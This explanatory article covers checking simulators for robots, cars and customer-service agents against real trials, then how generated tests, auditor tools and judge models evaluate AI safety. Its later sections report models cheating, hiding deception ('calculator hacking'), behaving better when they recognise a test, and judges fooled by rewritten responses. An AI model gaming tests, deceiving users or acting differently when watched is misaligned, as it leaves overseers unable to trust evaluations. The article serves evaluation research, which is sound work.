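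Developers of driving systems sometimes test them on fixed inputs, playing a recorded drive and measuring how far the planned route is from the human driver's. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on a benchmark of this kind and on one where the car's decisions affect what happens next. Distance from the human route hardly predicted the interactive scores, with a correlation of −0.36 that could easily be chance. A fixed-input score that accounts for safety and progress predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.90. A good fixed-input test can therefore be a useful screen, although both benchmarks are substitutes for road tests.

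### How small errors add up

Suppose a video model generates a robot trial one second at a time, and each second has a 1% chance of containing a mistake that changes what happens next, such as a cup sliding when it should stay still. The chance of no such mistake is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, in a 20-second trial and 37% in a 100-second trial. By the distance bound in the previous section, the simulated success rate for 20-second trials could be off by as much as 18 percentage points.

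Mistakes also do more damage in longer trials. After a mistake, the robot reacts to the wrong scene, and the next image builds on that reaction. If mistakes are never corrected, the scene is wrong for an average of 2.0 seconds in a 20-second trial and 7.2 seconds in a 40-second trial, 3.6 times as long.

World models predict how a scene will change after an action, but their predictions can drift from reality. If a model wrongly shows a cup sliding, a robot may reach for the cup's new position and succeed despite the error. The drift itself is easy to observe, though. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested several world models over 40 seconds. General-purpose video models often started with plausible images, but then the camera view drifted and objects turned into other objects.

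### Robots in generated video

Google DeepMind ran one of the most thorough tests of such a simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The researchers started with Veo 2, which generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. The new version takes the current camera image and a sequence of planned arm positions, and generates the images that should follow for all four of the robot's cameras together. The robot's policy, the model that chooses its movements, uses these images to plan the next movements, and the cycle continues for eight seconds.

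The researchers compared eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction from five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag. They ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests with altered scenes. The video model replaced the robot's real surroundings, but people still judged whether each generated video showed a success. Success rates in simulation ranked the eight versions accurately and had a strong linear correlation with real success rates, but they were lower than the real rates, so a developer could use this simulator to choose a version but not to estimate how often it will work.

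For the altered scenes, an image editor changed the first frame by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. The researchers then built the same scenes by hand. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce success the least, the cloth more, and the new object the most. The correlation between simulated and real success across the four conditions was 0.86. With only four points, chance alone would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence by itself.

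The simulator also helped find failures. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand after being told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside. Both behaviours also occurred when the researchers rebuilt the scenes with props.

Other video simulators make tasks easier than they are in reality, as the two in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did in a small comparison of three policies on three tasks. Developers therefore can't correct every video simulator by raising its scores by a standard amount.

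A comparison with real trials can also be an easier test for the simulator than real use would be. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) evaluated six policies from a public leaderboard in 90 matched sessions each. The world model replayed the actions recorded in the real trials, so the policies never had to react to a generated image. Recorded actions can also reveal the result, since a gripper that goes back for a second try probably failed on the first. A new policy tested only in simulation would provide no such clues, and its errors could accumulate.

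*PlayWorld* (2026) ran its policies inside the world model and reports a correlation of 0.88 with real results. It used 20 real trials per policy. With that few trials, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the real results.

Simulated and real success rates can also match when the outcomes of individual trials don't. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) replayed 105 real trials of seven policies. Its simulated success rates differed from the real ones by 4.8 percentage points on average, but it reproduced only a third of the real successes. The published percentages imply the following counts.

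| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated success | 3 | 7 |
| Simulated failure | 6 | 89 |

The simulator showed 10 successes and the real trials had 9, but only three trials succeeded in both. A simulator that showed every trial as a failure would have been off by just 8.6 points.

A developer can apply prediction-powered inference to simulations by running the same starting scenes in simulation and in reality, and using the real outcomes in place of human labels. The counts above give a ρ² of only about 0.06, so even an unlimited number of simulated trials would reduce the number of real trials needed by about 6%. The reduction would be much larger with a simulator that matched more individual outcomes.

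The largest of the 2026 studies is *GigaWorld-1*, which used 324,000 short segments of generated video from more than 100 teams in a competition. The researchers chained the segments into trials of 20 to 30 segments each, and people graded whether each trial ended as the real one had. World models that kept objects recognisable tended to get better grades (a correlation of 0.88). Models with more stable backgrounds tended to get worse grades (−0.45), because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background. A vision-language model's ratings of how realistically the robot touched objects correlated only weakly with the grades (−0.11).

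A simulator that works for one task may not work for another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on sweeping up trash and collecting clothes, and which model was most accurate depended on the task and on what the researchers measured.

### What driving companies claim and what they have compared

Waymo's cars have driven almost 200 million miles without a human driver, but those miles include few encounters with tornadoes or elephants. Waymo (2026) describes a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates camera images and matching lidar readings (distances measured with lasers). Engineers can change the weather by describing it in words, move other vehicles, or send the car on a different route from the recorded one. They can then ask, for example, whether the car could safely have driven on instead of yielding.

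Waymo claims these simulations are highly realistic and create a more rigorous safety benchmark, but acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in long simulations. Its announcement includes no figures comparing simulated results with results on the road.

The British company Wayve launched a similar product, GAIA-3, in December 2025. According to James (2025), Wayve says GAIA-3 is larger and more capable than its predecessor, GAIA-2, and that it built the model specifically to evaluate driving systems. These claims do not include a comparison with road data.

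In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), Xiaomi ran six versions of its driving policy in a generative world model and ranked them on dangerous lane changes and late braking. The rankings matched those from real-vehicle tests, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. Xiaomi doesn't explain why the correlations are negative. Perhaps the simulator gave points for good driving while the road tests counted incidents. The result is promising, but it covers only six versions and two kinds of mistake, and ranking versions is much easier than estimating how often a car will crash.

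*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested the narrower question of whether generated images change a driving model's decisions. The model's plans for generated and original images ended a median of 15 centimetres apart after four seconds, and it made the same decision to go or stop on 99.0% of frames. If the disagreements were independent, 63% of 100-frame runs would contain at least one, but they would probably cluster because neighbouring frames are so similar. However good the images are, the other vehicles in this simulation follow their recorded paths, so they don't brake when the tested car pulls out in front of them.

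A simulator can also reconstruct a real place. In preliminary tests, *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system on a real route and in two simulators. The system's simulated path was closer to its real one with reconstructed camera images than with ordinary computer graphics. Developers can check the simulation against a recording, but this approach works less well when the car leaves the recorded route.

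### When does a simulated result count as evidence?

Engineers have long had to decide whether to trust conventional simulators, which calculate movement from physical laws. They do this through a credibility assessment. The developer states what the simulator is for, compares its results with physical tests or other real measurements, and reports how much they differ. The simulator only has to be accurate enough for its stated purpose.

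For example, a simulator may predict that a car will stop in 38 metres when it actually takes 40 on a test track. The developer can then add a safety margin and expect the braking formula to hold at speeds between those tested. A video model has no such formula, so it may be accurate at 50 and 70 kilometres per hour but wrong at 60 on wet leaves.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a generative world model must be approved before its results can support a safety claim. One reason is that the model learns mostly from the actions of competent drivers. Its training data therefore includes few examples of what happens when a car brakes far too late, as a faulty driving policy may do.

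One proposal sets out five levels of evidence for simulators. At the first level, a simulator only produces coherent video. At the second, different actions lead to appropriately different results. The third requires a declared range of conditions and a maximum trial length, and a way to detect and refuse anything outside them. The fourth requires a method for distinguishing the simulator's failures from those of the policy being tested. The fifth requires a measured correlation with real outcomes. Results count as evidence only at this level and only within the declared range.

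The lower levels are useful checks. When Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, the one with better-looking video was worse at following the car's actions. But they haven't established that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order, and the third requires a general method for detecting unfamiliar conditions, which doesn't exist yet. Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving transport, describes a project in which Wayve and Warwick Manufacturing Group are developing their own framework for assessing simulators.

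### Simulated customers and real people

τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier, uses the same idea for conversations. One LLM receives a goal, such as returning an item or changing a flight, and plays the customer. The benchmark has 115 shopping tasks and 50 airline tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 LLMs with 451 people who played the customer in all 165 tasks. The table gives the share of customer messages with each feature, identified by matching words and patterns.

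| Feature | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short message | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tries a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, while people left things out and waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain or blame the agent.

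All this makes the agent's work easier. An agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose LLMs than with people. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

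Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on the shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That 8.9-point gap is as large as many differences between competing agents.

They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six simulated success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. American participants who spoke Standard American English had almost the same average, 50.6%, but those who spoke African American Vernacular English averaged 39.4%. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people in this age group spoke African American Vernacular English. A simulator that gives one overall average would hide these differences.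 Among younger adults, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between countries.

Even for the group whose average matched, simulated and human success differed by 11.7 points on a typical task. The averages matched because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Across all American participants, people succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where the simulated customer had always failed. Some of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times, and a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail all five times in 33% of cases.

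People who role-play customers are also an imperfect standard for judging simulators. In 45 failed conversations with people, Seshadri and colleagues attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user, compared with 40.0% in simulated conversations. Participants can make the same mistakes as real customers, such as misunderstanding the agent or giving the wrong order number, but they can also misread the instructions or forget part of the assigned goal, which is less likely to happen to someone who really wants a refund. The success rates with people may therefore be somewhat too low, and simulators may overestimate success by somewhat less than it appears.

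The benchmark's rule for success is another source of error. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed under this rule to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can't see whether the agent changed the wrong record, so a developer needs the database check as well as their ratings.

Making simulated customers more realistic takes more than telling them to be rude. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. The simulated customers became more human in some respects, but their overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

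Neither study shows how well simulated customers rank different agents, because each used a single agent for its main comparison with people. Some of the more direct evidence still comes from Nubank's four agent versions, though the simulator swapped the middle two in its ranking.

### Tuning an agent inside the simulator

A simulator may be accurate for today's agent but become misleading once the developer uses it to improve that agent. Suppose a robot has a careful grasp that works 60% of the time and a hasty one that works 30% of the time. The simulator wrongly counts 10% of failed careful grasps as successes, and 80% of failed hasty grasps, which usually end with the gripper very close to the object. It therefore gives success rates of 64% for the careful grasp and 86% for the hasty one, so a developer who relied on it would favor the worse grasp.

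The careful grasp then scores 64% in simulation and the hasty one 86%. A developer who trains the robot to maximise its simulated score will teach it the hasty grasp, and real success will fall from 60% to 30%. Nobody has to intend this, and the robot doesn't need to know that it is in a simulation. (A model that does recognise a test creates a further problem, which matters most for safety.)

The example is invented, but *DreamTrue* (2026) found the same error in existing world models, which often showed failed grasps as completed tasks. The line fitted to their results implies that a policy that never succeeded would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. Further training on altered actions removed nearly all of this bias, though the researchers checked the results against a physics simulator, not real robots.

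An agent trained with simulated customers can learn similar shortcuts. If the customers always supply an order number when asked, the agent can learn to demand it in the first message and never learn to help someone who has lost it.

Training in a simulator can still work. Both of the Nubank candidates that passed screening in simulation improved results with real customers. But a score from the simulator that trained an agent is weak evidence that the agent has improved. Xiaomi, for example, also trains a driving policy inside its world model, so the agreement between simulated and real results that it found for six earlier versions may not hold for a version trained there. A second simulator would catch some of the shortcuts an agent learns in the first, but the two may share errors, as judges from different companies often do.

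### Checking the simulator against real trials

Simulators for robots, cars and chat agents need much the same check. The developer first runs several versions of the agent in matched simulated and real trials. Some of the versions should be bad, because a simulator that has been used only with good ones may not reproduce failures accurately. The comparison should cover average success, how the versions rank and the outcomes of individual trials. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulations for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain. If developers use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should use different ones to check it.

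The developer then states what the real trials covered. For the Veo simulator, this would be tabletop tasks of up to eight seconds with one type of robot. For simulated customers, it would be the tasks and the customers' languages and dialects. Success on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones, because errors accumulate.

Finally, the developer has to notice when the agent leaves that range. Suppose a bank has checked its simulated customers only in conversations about late cards, and a new version of the assistant starts offering refunds. The conversations are still about late cards, but nobody has compared how simulated and real customers react to an offer of money. The bank should log what the assistant does in simulation, compare it with what earlier versions did in the real trials, and run new trials when it finds behavior that the earlier versions didn't show.

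When a failure would do little harm, the new trials should include a few versions that failed in the simulator. Otherwise the developer can discover that the simulator passes bad versions, but not that it fails good ones.

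## Can generated tests show that a model is safe?

When a failure would do serious harm, a developer can't try a model that might be unsafe on a few customers. Developers therefore rely heavily on invented situations to test whether a model will deceive its users, sabotage their code or help someone make a weapon.

A generated test can reveal a fault even though the situation is invented. If a model deletes a company's backups and then denies it, that is evidence against the model, whoever wrote the test. A person should still read the transcript, because the judge may have misread it. Even then, the result may be unclear. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals could run influence campaigns, and it scored in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated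 people.

A clean result is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose a model has no failures in 3,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of this would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1 in 1,000. That limit applies only to the kinds of situation tested. If every trial was a short chat, the result puts no limit on the failure rate in week-long coding projects.

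The calculation also assumes that the judge catches every failure. A judge that misses a random third of failures raises the limit only to about 1.5 in 1,000. But if it always misses one kind of failure, such as a lie that only a chemist would spot, the test puts no limit on how often that kind occurs.

### From written questions to automated audits

Model-written tests of behaviour go back to 2022, when Ethan Perez and colleagues published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had a language model write large sets of short questions, many with yes-or-no answers, about topics such as whether the model being tested would accept a shutdown. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back. But a model may answer a question about shutdown one way and act differently when someone tries to stop it halfway through a task.

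Newer tools put the model in that situation. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, uses one model to audit another. A person writes a seed, which is a short description of a situation, such as a user in a manic episode who wants encouragement. An auditor model writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a deployed model receives) and plays a user it invents. When the evaluated model calls a tool, the auditor makes up the result. If the evaluated model resists, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as sycophancy, citing the messages behind each score. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 seeds and 38 qualities.

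Letting an auditor go back and retry helps it find failures but inflates the failure rate. If a model fails on 10% of attempts, an auditor with five independent attempts will find at least one failure 41% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), scores also depend on how many seeds give a model the chance to show a behaviour, and because that number is largely arbitrary, the scores are meaningful mainly for comparing models.

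Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, introduced a companion tool for measuring how often a known behaviour occurs. It has four stages.

1. A model reads a description of the behaviour, with any examples, and works out what to look for.
2. It writes detailed scenarios, each with a user, a system prompt and a setting.
3. A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario, without going back, until it elicits the behaviour or runs out of turns.
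4. A judge scores each transcript, and a second judge summarises the whole set.

Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7 out of 10. Bloom writes its scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so this share isn't the rate that users will experience. It also depends on which model plays the user. In one experiment, models with a planted habit called "increasing pep" scored about six points higher than ordinary ones with most models playing the user, but only one point higher with GPT-5. A developer who used only GPT-5 could easily have missed the habit.

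Repeating a scenario adds less information than writing a new one. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some consistently produced the behaviour and others consistently did not. If every repeat of a scenario gave the same result, 3,000 trials made from 30 scenarios would be worth only 30 independent trials. If none of the trials produced the behaviour, the upper limit on its rate would then be nearly 10% instead of 0.1%.

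In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, to keep the tool independent of any AI lab. Petri 3.0 incorporates Bloom. Its add-on, Dish, can run tests with the real system prompt and surrounding software that a model has in use.

### Checking the judges

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably raised both correlations.

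In another test, hidden instructions gave ten models one odd habit each, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from ordinary models. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong habit, but much weaker evidence that it can detect behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations or that a model tries to hide.

Sometimes a program can do part of the judge's work. *Fig* (2026) tests models in multiplayer games, where a judge gives scores and the rules also allow a program to check some behaviour.

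*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested how judges respond to changes in the material they grade, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as the judges. The table shows how often, on average, they gave the expected verdict on samples from FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse, and HarmBench, which covers harmful content.

| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
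|---|---|---|
| None (repeated copies) | 83% | 68% |
| Spacing, blank lines or indentation | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| More words, same content | 65% | 77% |
| Rewritten to reverse the correct verdict | 50% | 63% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout affects judges more than wording does. The HarmBench results fit this conclusion, but on FORTRESS the judges did worse after a paraphrase than after a change of layout. Each test also had only about ten responses, so one changed verdict moves a judge's figure by about ten points.

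The last row is more worrying for safety. When a rewrite turned an acceptable FORTRESS response into an unacceptable one, or the reverse, the judges gave the right verdict only half the time. GPT-4o mini wrote the rewrites, so some may have been faulty, although another model and a person checked them.

The researchers also edited 16 transcripts of AI agents so that each contained a violation. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet in this test, missed five of the violations, and the other judges missed two each. The samples are too small to rank the judges, but every judge missed at least an eighth of the violations.

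According to *Reliable to Expressive* (2026), Eiras and colleagues found in 2025 that small changes in style could shift a judge's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points. Responses designed to fool judges did more damage, leading some judges to call every harmful response safe.

### When a model recognises the test

An invented scenario may contain signs that it is a test, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a password left in an obvious place. A model that detects these signs may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it infers that nothing real is at stake.

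*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. GPT-5.2 identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each of six kinds of conventional test, and mistook 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations for tests. Some of the tests were easy to recognise because they looked like exam questions. But it also recognised 99.99% of transcripts from tests for scheming, in which a model has the opportunity to deceive its overseers.

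Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour. The effects may be growing. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) discusses these figures and points out that they don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

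*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which models had a chance to cheat on a task, and some prompts began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. That line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring program. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from letting it work this out itself. Still, a low rate of cheating on obvious traps is poor evidence that Fable 5.2 is honest elsewhere.

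Testers can make the scenarios more realistic. Petri 2.0 added more detailed seeds and a model that checks the auditor's messages and requests a rewrite if they seem implausible. For Claude models, the two changes together reduced signs of test awareness by a median of 47.3%. They also made several models take drastic action on their own initiative less often, apparently because the opportunities were now so subtle that the models missed them. A more realistic test can therefore find less unsafe behavior even when the model is no safer.

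In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. A judge then compared each audit with a real coding session and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the audit for the real session 4.6% of the time without these materials and 32.8% of the time with them. A rate of 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is reassuring about that model but not about later ones.

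Real material helped much less when the scenario was suspicious. For a story in which a model learns that someone will shut it down, a more detailed seed raised the figure to 15.0%, and adding real material raised it only to 19.3%. Genuine conversations about harmful subjects also tended to look like tests to the judge. If a model treats all high-stakes situations as possible tests, even real ones, its behaviour in tests may carry over to real use.

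### Tests built from real conversations

Williams and colleagues avoid most of these signs by starting from real conversations. They take one that a user had with an earlier model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. A judge then checks the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these reconstructed conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

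The conversations are a random sample of earlier traffic, so the share of bad replies is also a forecast of the failure rate after release. The researchers compared these forecasts for several GPT-5 models with the rates in later ChatGPT traffic. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 comparisons, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts got it right in 7.

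The forecasts of actual rates were less successful. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the later rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the reconstructed software and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

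The same judge produced both the forecasts and the later rates. If it misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low. This check therefore supports the choice of conversations but not the accuracy of the judge.

Outside testers don't have access to ChatGPT's traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to estimate how often models misbehave. For three recent models, the estimates were on average within a factor of about three of the real rates. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six types of misbehaviour most closely linked to agents, because WildChat contains mostly short chats.

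Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found anything wrong with their replies. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri tests for deception and sabotage in elaborate scenarios, while some WildChat conversations are just people saying hello. Perhaps ordinary conversations reveal a general tendency that also matters when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right, so the agreement can't show that either test measures rare, dangerous behaviour.

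Tests built from real conversations can also miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a test with 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Invented scenarios are still necessary for such cases because they can concentrate on dangerous situations.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful. A judge that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces 95 true flags and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Someone who used the share of flagged messages as the failure rate would report about 1%, a hundred times the true rate.

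Correcting the rate with the judge's error rates, as described earlier, requires knowing those error rates very precisely. If the judge wrongly flags 1.01% of harmless messages instead of 1%, that adds 100 false flags, as many as there are harmful messages.

People could read all 10,094 flagged messages and find the 95 harmful ones. The other five are among the 989,906 unflagged messages, which nobody has a reason to read. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 5% chance of finding any of the five.

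A second judge can reduce the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first, made independent errors and had to confirm every flag, about 90 true flags and 100 false ones would remain. But judges often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

### MagicSchool's 21 judges

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had this problem on a large scale. It uses judge models to review replies later, separately from the moderation that alerts teachers immediately. In six months the judges reported 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks, and a second model disagreed with 94% of those reports. A supplier's update to a judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't become less accurate.

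*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes how the company revised 21 judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure. Most now grade a reply up to five times and flag it only if it fails every time. The team also chose the best model for each judge and relaxed the instructions. For example, the sycophancy judge used to flag a reply for three phrases of excessive praise. It now needs at least five, and the praise must visibly crowd out the teaching.

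The number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88 on 2,482 invented school requests answered by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers confirmed 24 of the original flags and 43 of the new ones, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 49%. This is a large practical improvement because analysts can read 88 flags. But the team had tuned the judges on the same requests and used partly automatic rules to review the original flags. The share of correct flags on real school traffic could be quite different.

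The increase from 24 to 43 confirmed failures also means that the old judges missed some failures or the first review wrongly dismissed them. Nobody labelled the replies that no judge flagged, so the number of failures still undetected is unknown.

The team built 570 severe cases, such as a reply that ignores a student's disclosure of self-harm, to check that the relaxed judges still caught serious failures. The revised judges caught all of them. Before the changes, the judge for mathematical errors had caught only 73% of its cases.

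This set helps catch changes that make the judges worse. The team rejected one version of the student safety judge because it passed a reply that answered an academic question and ignored the student's distress. But the perfect score doesn't measure how many real failures the judges miss. The team kept a case only if a person found the failure unambiguous and several LLM judges agreed. That rule excludes failures that people can see and LLMs can't, which a test of LLM judges most needs to include. Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and say they found no other way to build a stable check.

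Flagging a reply only when every judging attempt fails it makes subtle failures especially easy to miss. If a judge fails an obvious case 99% of the time, five independent attempts will all fail it 95% of the time. If it fails a subtler case 70% of the time, all five will fail it only 17% of the time. MagicSchool records split verdicts but doesn't put them in the main queue for analysts.

A more realistic check is to plant failures in real material. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) added problems such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions to AI coding sessions, and tested 16 models on 2,904 sessions. The tester still decides what the planted failures look like, so people have to read real replies that the judges passed to find failures that nobody thought to plant. They can read a larger share of the replies the judges disagreed on, where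 failures are probably more common, as long as they also sample the rest and weight the results to match the full traffic.
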